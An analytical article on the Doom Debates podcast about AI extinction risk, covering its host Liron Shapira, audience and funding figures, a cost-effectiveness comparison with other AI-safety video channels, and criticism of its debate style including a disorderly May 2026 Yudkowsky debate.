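# Reception and criticism of the Doom Debates podcast

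## What Doom Debates is and who watches it

Doom Debates is a YouTube show and podcast about whether advanced artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Its host, the software entrepreneur Liron Shapira, launched it in June 2024 and releases one or two episodes a week. The show's slogan is "What's your P(doom)?" P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People define "doom" differently and set different time limits, so two guests who give the same number may mean different things.

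The show is about AI existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. A doomer is someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely. Some people use the word as an insult, but Shapira calls himself a doomer.

### How the show began

Shapira studied computer science, founded small startups and runs Relationship Hero, a relationship coaching company. Six months before the podcast launched, he put his P(doom) at 50% by 2040 (*Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*). He called that a ballpark figure and said anything from 10% to 90% would describe his view about as well.

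Shapira took the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for about two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a 2025 crossover episode with the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, Shapira recalled finding Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2007, as a 20-year-old student. Those posts became the core of LessWrong, the online forum of the "rationalist" community. Shapira assumed for years that the danger was decades away, but he changed his mind because of ChatGPT.

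The show grew out of arguments on Twitter. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, a talk to video makers on a fellowship in San Francisco, Shapira (2026) described debating "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster, and the well-known hacker George Hotz. He also led chants at protests by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, and spoke for the doomers on *Dr. Phil*. He finally started the show because he was annoyed that people such as the investor Marc Andreessen kept dismissing the danger on friendly podcasts while the host nodded along.

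Shapira also participates in the field he covers. In an episode description on the show's Apple Podcasts page, he says he is a recommender in the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to give away $20 million to $40 million.

### Formats and aims

The show is named for its debates, which Shapira often structures around what he calls the Doom Train, a list of the steps in the argument for AI doom. He asks the guest about each step in turn: whether superintelligence will arrive soon, how far a mind can exceed human intelligence, whether a very intelligent AI would become moral on its own, whether it would seek power, and whether engineers will manage to control it anyway. Guests "get off" at the step they reject. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, got off at the first step because he thinks the present AI boom may well fade as earlier ones did.

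The show has no sharp line between interviews and debates. Shapira told the fellows that an episode with a guest he mostly agrees with may be 80% interview and 20% debate, and that with any guest he has to draw out a position before he can argue with it.

In a reaction episode, Shapira plays someone's statements and answers them without that person taking part. He wrote in August 2024 that these episodes are quick to make, let him feature prominent people who have not agreed to come on, and bring in those people's followers. He also said he can argue better when he does not have to do it in real time. His comments appeared on *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, the show's page on the donation site Manifund. One reaction episode replaced a debate after the YouTuber David Shapiro backed out.

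Shapira expected to need fewer reaction episodes as better-known guests accepted his invitations, and they did become less common. In Doom Debates' *Sitemap* for 2024, thirteen of the 54 titles carry the label "Liron Reacts", and several other episodes are reactions without the label. None of the about ten episodes that Doom Debates listed between mid-February and late March 2026 has the label. They are debates, interviews, a call-in session and recordings of Shapira's appearances elsewhere. The show's guests have included the physicist Max Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University.

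Shapira says the show aims to raise awareness of AI existential risk and to improve the quality of debate about it. He says it will have succeeded at the second when prominent people can no longer give their opinions on AI unchallenged or ignore an invitation to defend them. In February 2026 he estimated that the show was at about 1% of where it needs to be. About one in ten of his invitations led to an appearance, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not replied to theirs.

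### The size of the audience

Nearly all the audience figures come from Shapira himself, who takes them from his own YouTube and podcast accounts and usually quotes them when asking for money or advising other video makers. This doesn't mean they are false, but he chooses which measure to quote and keeps changing it.

| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 25,600 views and 5,800 watch-hours in the two months since launch; about 1,400 views per recent episode | Doom Debates |
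| 2025 | 5,000 views an episode, up from 1,000 six months before | Doom Debates |
| Mid-2025 | 30,000 watch-hours a month | Shapira |
| Late 2025 | 40,000 views a month | Doom Debates |
| February 2026 | About 2,000 watch-hours a video | Shapira |
| September 2026 | Over 20,000 YouTube watch-hours and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month | Doom Debates |

A view means little more than that someone started a video, and Shapira says at least half of viewers leave within the first minute. Watch-hours, the total time all viewers spend watching, are a better measure for a show with episodes this long because they reflect how long people stay. In August 2024, the average view lasted thirteen and a half minutes, about 15% of an episode.

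The claim of 30,000 watch-hours a month does not fit the other rows of the table. If the 40,000 monthly views of late 2025 had produced 30,000 hours, the average view would have lasted 45 minutes. At the 2024 average, those views come to about 9,000 hours. The February 2026 figure of 2,000 hours a video, at one or two videos a week, gives between 9,000 and 17,000 hours a month. These estimates are roughly consistent with each other and with a rise to 20,000 by September 2026. Shapira may have misspoken in 2025, or had one exceptional month. He also said then that the audience was doubling about every three months, which would have brought it to nearly a million hours a month by September 2026.

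The discrepancy affects whether the show has met Shapira's own standard for growth. In August 2024 he wrote that the project would not have gone as he hoped if, at any point before it reached 250,000 subscribers, viewership failed to grow by half over twelve months. The show has probably met that standard if growth is measured from its late 2025 views, but viewership has shrunk if it is measured from his own figure of 30,000 hours.

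The podcast figures show growth more clearly, from about 60 downloads an episode in August 2024 to a few hundred listens an episode in February 2026 and then to the 10,000 downloads a month on the fundraising page. A download doesn't mean that anyone listened, because podcast apps often fetch episodes automatically. The monthly total also includes downloads of old episodes, and Rephonic's *Doom Debates!*, an entry in a commercial podcast directory, counted 170 episodes by June 2026. Adding listeners to viewers would count some people twice, since 30% of respondents to a 2024 poll on the YouTube channel said they also listened to the podcast.

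Rephonic lists an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 stars, based on 70 ratings. This is one of the few measures that do not come from Shapira, but people who rate a podcast tend to like it.

### Subscribers, and who they are

In the transcript of his February 2026 talk, Shapira says the channel has 150K YouTube subscribers, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The channel had 640 subscribers in August 2024 and reached 1,000 that autumn, so it would have grown about 150-fold in roughly sixteen months, while views per episode rose only severalfold. Two thousand watch-hours per video is roughly 9,000 views at the 2024 average watch time per view, which is few for a channel with 150,000 subscribers. Advertising brought in $400 a month.

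The most likely explanation is that the transcript is wrong and Shapira said, or meant to say, 15K. Later in the same talk he said that a show with 25 to 50 times his audience could live on advertising, then suggested that 500,000 would be enough on YouTube. If he meant subscribers, those multiples put his own audience between 10,000 and 20,000. The show's 2026 fundraising page gives no subscriber count, though a count of 150,000 would have been worth including, and Rephonic shows its count only to paying customers. The question remains unsettled, so the 150,000 figure is not a reliable measure of the show's reach.

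Shapira says 96% of the subscribers are male and 80% are from the United States, Britain and Canada. He is unhappy about the gender imbalance and attributes it to the rationalist and AI-risk communities, which were heavily male from the start. When one of the fellows suggested inviting more women, Shapira agreed that the show could use more, but said the few women who speak on the subject get many requests.

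These percentages suggest that the show's viewers are still mainly the kind of people who were already arguing about AI risk online, rather than the "mainstream" public Shapira says he makes it for. However, the data cover only country and sex, so they don't show what viewers believed before they found the channel.

### Who pays for it

For the first year Shapira worked unpaid and spent about $250 a month, mostly his own money, on clips and thumbnails. Then a viewer donated one Bitcoin. Shapira hired a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, who had worked on communications for the campaign group ControlAI, and paid contractors to build a studio.

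By September 2026, viewers had donated over $250,000, according to Doom Debates. Of the 78 donors, one gave $200,000, three gave $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000, 22 gave between $1,000 and $5,000 each, and 52 gave $500 or less. The largest donor supplied between half and three quarters of the money, depending on the exact size of the smaller gifts.

In an August 2026 appeal, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira reported just over $200,000 from viewers, including $150,000 from the largest donor. Most of the increase by September came from a single $50,000 gift. The total can therefore jump without any change in the show's general popularity.

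The show costs $150,000 a year to produce, of which $120,000 is the producer's salary and the rest pays for interns and other outside help. Shapira has taken no income from the show and has promised to take none through 2027. Advertising and Substack subscriptions each bring in about $5,000 a year. At $10 a month, the Substack income equals roughly forty subscribers paying for a full year. The 77 donors other than the largest have together given enough to cover five to fifteen months of costs.

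The donations are good evidence that a few people care a great deal about the show, since giving $1,000 to something that is free to watch takes more commitment than clicking on a video. They are poor evidence of broad support, and Shapira does not really present them as evidence of it. He told the fellows that his model depends on a handful of viewers who care about the cause and have a lot of money, some of them early buyers of cryptocurrency.

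### Whether anyone changes their mind

In the crossover episode, Shapira said that a debate usually doesn't change the guest's P(doom), and that his greatest victory was a guest whose estimate rose by five percentage points. This was evidently Liam Robins, who went from 3% to 8% in a two-part conversation with Shapira in 2025.

Shapira wants viewers to hear both positions, move towards taking doom seriously, and then support AI safety laws and PauseAI's protests. He says that persuading guests was never the goal. Views, hours, downloads and donations do not measure whether the show has this effect on viewers, because someone may watch for ninety minutes out of agreement, irritation or interest in a famous guest. In August 2024 Michaël Trazzi, a fellow podcaster considering a donation, asked for data on this effect. Shapira promised to survey his audience and to count how many people the show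 sent to PauseAI's online chat group. Two years later, neither result appears on the Doom Debates fundraising page.

In a comment on the page, one donor, Mariano, writes that Shapira inspires them "to get more involved in AI safety advocacy". Mariano is describing an effect of the show, but already liked it enough to pay for it. In the autumn of 2026 another commenter, Serhat, proposed that each debate end with both sides stating what evidence would change their minds, so that viewers could check the answers later. Shapira replied that he would try it on some guests.

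## How Doom Debates compares with other AI-risk channels

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) estimated how much useful viewing ten AI-risk channels produced per dollar spent on them, and placed Doom Debates near the bottom. Abramovitch believed it was the first public attempt of its kind. The estimates are rough, and several of the creators dispute the figures for their channels.

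### How the ranking worked

Abramovitch gathered the data and called the project *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can check them and change the assumptions. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), which he calculated as follows:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

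The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the views and length of every video on a channel, then assumed the average viewer watched 33% of each one. When creators sent him their own viewing data, he used that instead.

Abramovitch set the other three terms using his own judgement. The audience score is 1 for a random person in the world and rises for viewers with more influence, money or relevant talent. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has made explainers about AI safety for about ten years. A video scores 0.5 if Abramovitch would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles. Alignment runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

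If 10,000 people start a 30-minute video and watch a third of it on average, the video gets about 100,000 viewer-minutes. Multiplying by scores of 6, 0.5 and 1 gives 300,000 QAVM, or 150 QAVM per dollar if the video cost $2,000. Abramovitch found that good channels had between 150 and 300 QAVM per dollar.

He counted unpaid work as a cost, and asked creators who took no salary what they would earn at market rates. He argued that their time has other uses, that few people work for nothing indefinitely, and that a channel could otherwise improve its score by not paying anyone. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from the total cost.

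Manifund, which published the study in its newsletter, is also Doom Debates' fiscal sponsor, a registered charity through which donors can make tax-deductible gifts to the show. Austin Chen works at Manifund, and Abramovitch helps decide where some of its grants go. In Manifund's edition of the study, Chen wrote that Manifund might put more effort into AI safety videos. Both men therefore have some interest in finding that such videos are good value, but they evidently didn't use the study to flatter Doom Debates.

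### Where Doom Debates came

Michael Dickens reworked the figures in the comments and ranked Doom Debates third from bottom. Its fidelity score was 0.4, compared with 0.5 for both the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Dickens recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, then twice more by combining views with viewer-minutes. Doom Debates came last all three times. The combined score below is the geometric mean of the two measures, each divided by its average across the ten channels.

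| Channel | Main format | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | Short clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | Explainers | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | Explainers | 35 | 1.52 |
| FLI podcast | Interviews | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Interviews | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | Talk shows | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | Explainers | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | Interviews | 7 | 0.27 |
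| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | Debates and interviews | 1 | 0.06 |

These scores imply that Doom Debates had about 13% of the ten-channel average for viewer-minutes per dollar, and Miles about 24%. Abramovitch credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar, so Doom Debates must have had roughly 18 per dollar.

Doom Debates' 18 viewer-minutes per dollar is still more than advertising buys, which Abramovitch estimated at about eight viewer-minutes per dollar spent promoting an existing YouTube video. But it is far below the channels he rated well. Even with full marks for alignment and the audience score of 6 that he gave Cognitive Revolution, 18 viewer-minutes would come to only 43 QAVM.

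The low score depends heavily on the decision to count unpaid work as a cost, which Abramovitch said affected Doom Debates "quite severely". If only the roughly $250 that Shapira spent each month is counted, the show's 5,800 watch-hours in its first two months come to about 700 viewer-minutes per dollar. If he worked on the show full-time and his time was worth $100,000 a year, the figure drops to 20.

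Abramovitch was right to include Shapira's time, since a donor who wants more shows like this one will usually have to pay someone to host them. But for a donor deciding whether to support this show, Shapira's labour is free as long as he keeps his promise to take no income.

### Disputes over the numbers

Dickens preferred counting views to counting minutes watched because he thinks the hundredth minute someone watches matters much less than the first. Counting views puts a show with ninety-minute episodes at a disadvantage. Abramovitch, who thinks the value of extra minutes declines only slightly, asked in reply when anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. Neither had data on what viewers did afterwards. Dickens also doubted one of his two combined rankings because it nearly matched the ranking by views.

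The creators mostly disputed the input figures. Trazzi, who makes The Inside View as well as the TikTok clips, said Abramovitch had undercounted the clips' watch time by a factor of ten. If he was right, Doom Debates also ranked last on viewer-minutes per dollar, because only the clips had ranked below it. Miles calculated that errors in the funding and viewing figures used for him had understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold, partly because Abramovitch had left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile.

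Trazzi also pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the FLI podcast were for the Future of Life Institute's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast itself had about one million. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel. With the $500,000 cost used in the study, the podcast would have about two views per dollar instead of 35, much closer to Doom Debates.

Trazzi also thought the study overestimated how much of a podcast people watch. Abramovitch's default was 33%, which Trazzi considered about three times too high, since viewers watch an average of 12% of his own most popular podcasts. The figure for Doom Debates in August 2024 was about 15%, so Abramovitch roughly doubled the show's viewing time if he used his default. The objection doesn't apply to the show if Shapira sent him the real data.

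The errors are so large that the exact order means little, but only a very large error would move Doom Debates into the top half. It got about an eighth of the average viewer-minutes per dollar, and not all of the known corrections to other channels' figures would improve its relative position.

### Whether growth should count

Shapira did not dispute the figures but objected that the method is unfair to young projects, which spend money before they have an audience. He said that even Nvidia or the podcaster Lex Fridman would have ranked low on first-year results. He would rather estimate the show's expected value, including the chance that it keeps growing exponentially and greatly influences how people discuss AI. Dickens agreed that most of the show's value comes from the chance that it "blows up".

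Abramovitch had anticipated this argument because many creators had asked him to include their future growth. He refused, saying that everyone would make a case for their own channel, but he advised funders to consider growth rates. This seems reasonable, since a host's optimism doesn't belong in a ranking of past results, and such a ranking can't settle whether to fund a new show.

A year of further growth provides a partial test. The arithmetic that follows is neither Abramovitch's nor Shapira's. At 20,000 YouTube watch-hours a month, viewers spend 14.4 million minutes a year on the show. Divided by its annual production budget of $150,000, that is 96 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any quality adjustment and with nothing for Shapira's time. Adding a salary lowers it:

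| Value of Shapira's time | Total annual cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150,000 | 96 |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 72 |
| $100,000 | $250,000 | 58 |
| $250,000 | $400,000 | 36 |

Abramovitch used $100,000 a year for two other creators and $250,000 for the host of Cognitive Revolution. At $100,000, Doom Debates now gets about three times the 18 viewer-minutes per dollar that the 2025 figures imply. Shapira was therefore partly right, because a September 2025 snapshot understated what the show could do a year later. Part of the gap comes from comparing one recent year with an average over the show's whole life, including the months when almost nobody watched.

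These figures are not directly comparable to Abramovitch's 150 to 300, because his are quality-adjusted. If the show scored 6 for audience, 0.4 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, each viewer-minute would count as 2.4 QAVM, and 58 would become 138. With an audience score of 2, the lowest he gave any channel, it would become 46. The audience score alone therefore determines whether the show comes close to a good channel or falls far short of one.

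The update also leaves out the podcast. If each of its 10,000 monthly downloads led to half an hour of listening, total time would rise by a quarter. However, the $150,000 excludes marketing, and Shapira lists YouTube advertising among the uses of donations, so the show may have bought some of those watch-hours.

### Comparing like with like

More broadly, Trazzi complained that the ranking mixes channels that do different jobs. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) separated people who come up with new ideas from those who spread them, and put Doom Debates with the interview podcasts in the second group. He recommended comparing channels only within a category and looking for gaps in a viewer's path from first hearing about AI risk to working on it.

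#### Explainers

Explainers such as those by Miles, Rational Animations and AI in Context are for people who know little about the subject, and they can reach far more viewers than a debate show. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 8.9 million views and 1.4 million watch-hours for AI in Context's first full-length video, which told the story of AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives rapidly. Each hour of viewing cost 11 cents, including staff time. The second video got 2.7 million views, at 39 cents per hour of viewing.

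The equivalent figure for Doom Debates is about 63 cents if Shapira's time is free and $1.04 if it costs $100,000 a year. This comparison is fairer than the one using QAVM because both figures use unadjusted hours. It also shows how much explainer videos depend on hits. 80,000 Hours had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and each video took the team nine to eleven weeks.

The average view of Doom Debates in its first two months lasted thirteen and a half minutes, compared with about nine and a half for both AI in Context videos. The longer viewing time may only mean that people who click on a long debate already care about the subject.

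#### Interview podcasts

Cognitive Revolution and the Dwarkesh Podcast are closer to Doom Debates in format, with long conversations and many guests from the AI industry, but both cover a wider range of subjects. Abramovitch left Dwarkesh Patel's show out of the ranking because he thought very few episodes were about AI safety, although Chen wanted to include it for its influential audience. In August 2026, Shapira estimated that Patel's show had about 25 times the total watch and listen time of his own. He also predicted that Doom Debates' figures could grow between ten and a hundredfold in one to three years. Growth in the middle of that range would take the show past Patel's present audience.

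Chen thought that audience size doesn't capture all of an interview's value. He said Shapira's conversation with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was valuable even if few people saw it, because it put Buterin's views on the record and gave him a reason to think about what to do. A debate that forces a prominent guest to defend a position could be valuable for the same reasons.

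Doom Debates is not yet among the first channels that come to mind, even for people likely to know it. Abramovitch asked roughly fifty people, most of them at two San Francisco gathering places for the AI and technology crowd, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. All named Miles first, and the next most common answers were Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context. Shapira's 2026 appeal lists his appearances on other programmes but no article about the show in an established news outlet.

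#### Channels that ask viewers to act

Trazzi argued that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He cited a May 2025 video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations. He thought this was because Siliconversations devoted its whole video to the request.

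Doom Debates would probably do badly on this measure now. When a video maker at Shapira's February 2026 talk asked what viewers should do, Shapira said he could give clearer instructions but didn't know which single action would help most. He suggested that sharing the show was among the most efficient actions. Trazzi also conceded that emails are a short-sighted test, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

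#### Shows that say doom is likely

Shapira told the same group that his is the only AI analysis show to say explicitly that P(doom) is high, apart from John Sherman's programmes, For Humanity and Warning Shots. He said Sherman is "not really the debater type" and lets guests get away with bad opinions. In the 2025 figures, Sherman's channel, The AI Risk Network, had eight times as many views per dollar as Doom Debates and about seven times as many viewer-minutes.

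The claim holds up only if "show" means a regular programme whose host keeps telling viewers that catastrophe is likely. Shapira's further claim that "nobody else will say it" is an exaggeration. One of the video makers listening, who publishes as FutureTense, had just put the chance of doom at about 80% if anyone builds superintelligence, well above Shapira's own 50%. The title of the Siliconversations video, *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, gives no probability but makes the danger clear.

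Shapira has a better case for the combination of regular debates and a host who openly expects disaster, which does seem to be rare. The explainers seldom debate opponents, and Cognitive Revolution and Patel don't organise their shows around the probability of extinction. But a donor can't tell from this rarity whether an hour of Doom Debates is worth more than an hour of Miles's videos.

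## Praise and criticism of the debates and of Shapira's style

The value of watching Doom Debates depends partly on what arguing with guests adds to an ordinary interview. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) gave the example of Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House. Listeners can read Ball's essays or hear him on a friendly podcast, but Shapira thinks they won't understand his position well until someone challenges it.

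Shapira usually restates what the guest has said, makes up a case the guest hasn't mentioned, and says what the guest's position seems to imply about it. The guest then accepts the implication or corrects him. In the crossover episode with The Bayesian Conspiracy, Shapira said that this kind of restatement probably makes up more than half of what he says in a debate. He needs most of two hours to pin down a position before he can say why he disagrees.

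Shapira also wants to answer the weak claims that friendly hosts let pass. The Doom Debates fundraising page lists replies to the investor Ben Horowitz, who compared open-source AI with nuclear proliferation, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who says AIs lack consciousness. But for now, most people who heard the original claims don't watch Doom Debates, so the replies don't reach them.

### Endorsements

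The fundraising page has nine quotations praising the show. Doom Debates chose them itself, so they don't show how common such opinions are, but two come from people with some reason to be unfriendly.

One endorser generally dislikes debates as a format, but says Shapira "is making the format work" by getting guests such as Max Tegmark and Ball to focus on how likely a catastrophe is. The other appeared on a podcast with Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, and Shapira answered the AI safety parts point by point in a reaction episode. This endorser calls the response great, "including the many parts" where Shapira harshly criticizes the endorser's arguments. Viewers may suspect that Shapira wins in reaction episodes because nobody is there to answer him, so it matters that at least one person he criticized thought he had been fair.

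One endorser likes that Shapira scrutinizes his own ideas too and doesn't simply berate people. A donor values him mainly as an interpreter of Yudkowsky. The donor often can't follow Yudkowsky's ideas and thinks Yudkowsky laughs at his own cleverness too often. Another supporter, atenahena, thinks most people lack something emotional rather than arguments, but still finds it useful to have an intellectual podcast ready for anyone who does wake up to the risk.

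In 2024 Shapira pointed to the comments under his videos as a sign of enthusiasm. Recent episodes averaged 83 comments, slightly more than most videos on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which had over 300 times as many subscribers. Trazzi agreed that this was encouraging but also wanted to see the number of dislikes, because controversial subjects attract comments too. In February 2026 Shapira said he doesn't get much hate, with a couple of commenters on a typical video calling it dumb and about fifty being nice. His style may disarm people, or it may just be that few of his opponents watch.

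### Trazzi's reservations

Trazzi's August 2024 comments on the Doom Debates fundraising page are among the most useful criticism of the show because he explained what he disliked and then returned after watching more. He had already seen Shapira debate several "tech optimists", including Hotz and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of an AI hardware startup, and thought Shapira had the stamina and patience for the job.

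Trazzi worried mainly that framing the debates as doomers against non-doomers could make people see AI safety as an "apocalyptic cult" instead of a technical field. He also thought one of the debates with Verdon might have done harm. Shapira had kept asking the same question about the inputs and outputs of what Verdon's startup was building. Trazzi thought the question was fair, but the repetition gave the audience the impression that Shapira wasn't engaging with Verdon's plan, and people on Twitter criticised Shapira for it.

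Shapira conceded nearly all of this. He called the Verdon exchange "my worst debate" and said every episode of Doom Debates was better. The exchange took place outside the show, so it is evidence about Shapira's habits more than about the programme. He agreed that the point about the name was fair and added that people in serious policy discussions see "doom" as a word for outsiders. He wanted to keep it while he built a passionate early audience, but might switch to something like "AI Safety Roundtable" once episodes reached 50,000 listens.

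The show hasn't reached that size and still has its name, so Shapira has only postponed the problem. His reasoning makes some sense, because early viewers already took the subject seriously and a blander title might have attracted nobody. But "doom" is most likely to put off the policymakers and prominent sceptics he now wants as guests.

Trazzi became more favorable after watching the beginning of most of the episodes. He thought that reaction videos filled a gap, that the viewers who commented clearly valued the work, and that the growth Shapira predicted was possible. He decided to donate a little, and to give more if the evidence improved. He still disliked how much time the episodes on David Shapiro and Bret Weinstein spent on "optimizers" and "paperclips", and he wanted more about how current language models could become dangerous. "Paperclips" refers to an old thought experiment in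 which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them.

Shapira hasn't really taken that advice. In the crossover episode, he said that language models seem well behaved largely because they can't yet do much damage, and that the older arguments will apply once developers add the missing ingredients. A May 2026 debate with an accelerationist who posts as lumpenspace still had a chapter on paperclips, according to the show's Apple Podcasts page. If Shapira is right about the missing ingredients, this emphasis on the older arguments is correct, though it serves viewers less well if they want to hear about current systems.

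### Confrontational but friendly

Shapira describes his own style as "direct, confrontational, but friendly". He wants guests to feel the discomfort of grappling with an idea, and he thinks a debate can be intense without anyone being "a dick". He also likes showmanship. His studio has a fire burning behind him and a figurine of a dog. In a segment called Logic Cop, he dresses as a policeman when he finds a flaw in someone's reasoning.

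Some viewers have found him too gentle. Before debating Robin Hanson, Shapira reviewed Hanson's writings and rehearsed by arguing Hanson's side against someone else. After reading the comments on the debate, he reported that most people thought it was good, but that critics said it came across more like an interview. This is a predictable result of his method, since he has little time left to challenge a guest's beliefs if he needs two hours to establish them.

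Eneasz, one of The Bayesian Conspiracy's hosts, complained to Shapira of "train fatigue" from going through every stop on the Doom Train and suggested picking the guest's one or two main objections. Shapira called this a good point and said he could find out a guest's biggest stops beforehand. He has changed the routine for some guests but not all. For an early 2026 episode with the economist Noah Smith, he listened to thousands of words of Smith's blog posts and brought quotations to ask about. For an episode with the streamer Destiny, he prepared little and used his usual argument.

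Shapira criticises himself more harshly. He compared the show to "camping" in a shooting game, where a player sits in one good spot and picks off whoever comes past. Steven, the other host, recognised this from the arguments about religion in the 2000s. He said that by the fiftieth debate you know which of three arguments is coming and have the answer ready, and it gets hard to listen as though you might be wrong. Shapira replied that the well-known atheist debaters were campers too and did a lot of good, and that somebody has to keep answering people who dismiss the danger.

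Shapira says that one guest, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, changed his mind by persuading him to take gradual disempowerment seriously. This is the idea that people slowly lose their economic leverage as AI does more of the work. The change is to his credit, but it added to the ways he thinks AI could lead to disaster. It would be stronger evidence of open-mindedness if a guest had talked him out of one he already believed in.

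John Alioto, an engineer who came on in April 2026, objected to how Shapira restated Yudkowsky's position. Alioto was arguing that Yudkowsky's language about enforcing a ban on advanced AI had encouraged violence. When Shapira explained what he took the proposal to be, Alioto interrupted, "you're restating his position incorrectly". Shapira opened the episode with this exchange, which suggests he thought it was entertaining and didn't mind viewers hearing it. Guests can correct a bad paraphrase of their own views, but here the two men disagreed about what Yudkowsky, who wasn't there, meant, so restating his view couldn't settle the dispute. The episode description nevertheless thanks Alioto for an "extremely respectful and good-faith debate".

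Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, of which Shapira is a member, criticized the debate format when he invited her to make the case against him. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told him that debates can suggest there are two equal sides and so "give a boost to the weaker side". She also thought he was playing with fire by investing in AI companies. She was otherwise gentle with him, and when he asked whether she was going easy on a friend, she said she might be.

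Her point about the format is serious for anyone who shares her view of the risk. Shapira tells viewers what he believes, but he also gives guests a long hearing and helps them put their case clearly. An undecided viewer may well leave thinking better of the guest's position.

### The Yudkowsky debate of May 2026

The hardest test of the approach came in May 2026, when Yudkowsky debated an anonymous Twitter user who described himself as the director of an AI lab. Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, shortened the user's long name to 47F and explained how the match came about. 47F had offered $5,000 for an opponent and was considering Shapira, who had volunteered, when he got Yudkowsky for $10,000 instead. The money was already in escrow, and Yudkowsky only had to turn up to receive it. As Shapira understood it, Yudkowsky didn't need the money but wanted strangers to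 have some way of proving they were serious.

Shapira said the debate was "not on the show" and would go on his personal YouTube channel, which he said had nothing to do with the word doom. But he announced it on a Doom Debates livestream, moderated it and discussed it on the next livestream, so it isn't surprising that people treated it as a Doom Debates event.

There were warning signs. 47F had been "talking smack for weeks", in Shapira's words, had predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording, and had given the show $100 with the comment "cuz i dum". Shapira and his producer spent part of the livestream trying to guess who 47F was, and even asked Google's Gemini to identify him from a screenshot. This was a poor way to treat someone whose debate Shapira was about to moderate. They treated it as a joke, but some viewers were unhappy and Shapira stopped.

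They recorded on Monday 4 May. 47F opened by announcing that he forfeited. He then demanded that Yudkowsky disavow violence against AI researchers, which Yudkowsky did. 47F also told the audience to ask an AI about several of his technical points, and he interrupted, yelled and swore. Shapira mostly just made the two men take turns.

47F may never have intended to debate. A commenter on an article by the Substack writer Defender of the Basic said that 47F, by his own account, had arranged the event in order to pay Yudkowsky. He supposedly believed that the payment would let him use trade libel and commercial disparagement law to restrict what Yudkowsky said about AI. If this is right, the $10,000 was a poor test of good faith, because it also suited someone who wanted something other than a debate.

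#### What people objected to

*Please Be Serious*, a post on LessWrong, called the event a farce that reflected badly on Yudkowsky and probably on the whole AI safety movement. It mostly criticizes Yudkowsky's decisions to debate an anonymous stranger and to wear a steampunk outfit. It also notes that he has few conventional credentials and argues that he has little charisma. The post cites a poll on a Reddit forum for fans of the writer Sam Harris, in which 300 of 571 people said not to take Yudkowsky seriously. It ends by asking him to keep writing but stop appearing in public.

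Almost none of this is a criticism of Doom Debates. Yudkowsky could have worn the same hat on any programme, and the poll has nothing to do with Shapira. The only complaints about the show are that the episode was "very flawed" and that 47F behaved as described. The post doesn't discuss the moderating, which was the part Shapira controlled. He could have muted 47F, ended the recording early, or asked beforehand for a short summary of 47F's argument.

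The post drew a few comments, mostly about clothes and charisma. One commenter defended Yudkowsky as an experienced speaker and called the debate a "pretty weird one-off" in which a man paid to rant at people who had come for the spectacle. Another thought it wise to avoid anonymous opponents. A third doubted that the debate had done much harm, since the video had only 17,000 views, though that is more than Doom Debates usually gets. The post's author replied that anyone who wants to portray Yudkowsky as a grifter can now point to the video, however few people watched it at the time.

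Defender of the Basic also faulted Yudkowsky for not taking the occasion seriously, but several readers disagreed. They said 47F was the one who came with nicknames, puns and very few facts, and that Yudkowsky had correctly judged what kind of conversation it would be. One reader thought the two could have had an interesting debate, "silly hats and all", if 47F had first looked up Yudkowsky's published views on violence and treaties.

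#### How the show responded

Shapira and Nagel discussed the reaction on a livestream on 8 May. Its chapter titles include "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment", after the talk-show host whose guests used to fight on stage, and "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", a YouTube comment. A later chapter is titled "Yud Wants Round 2". The titles suggest that Shapira saw the resemblance to trash television and found it funny.

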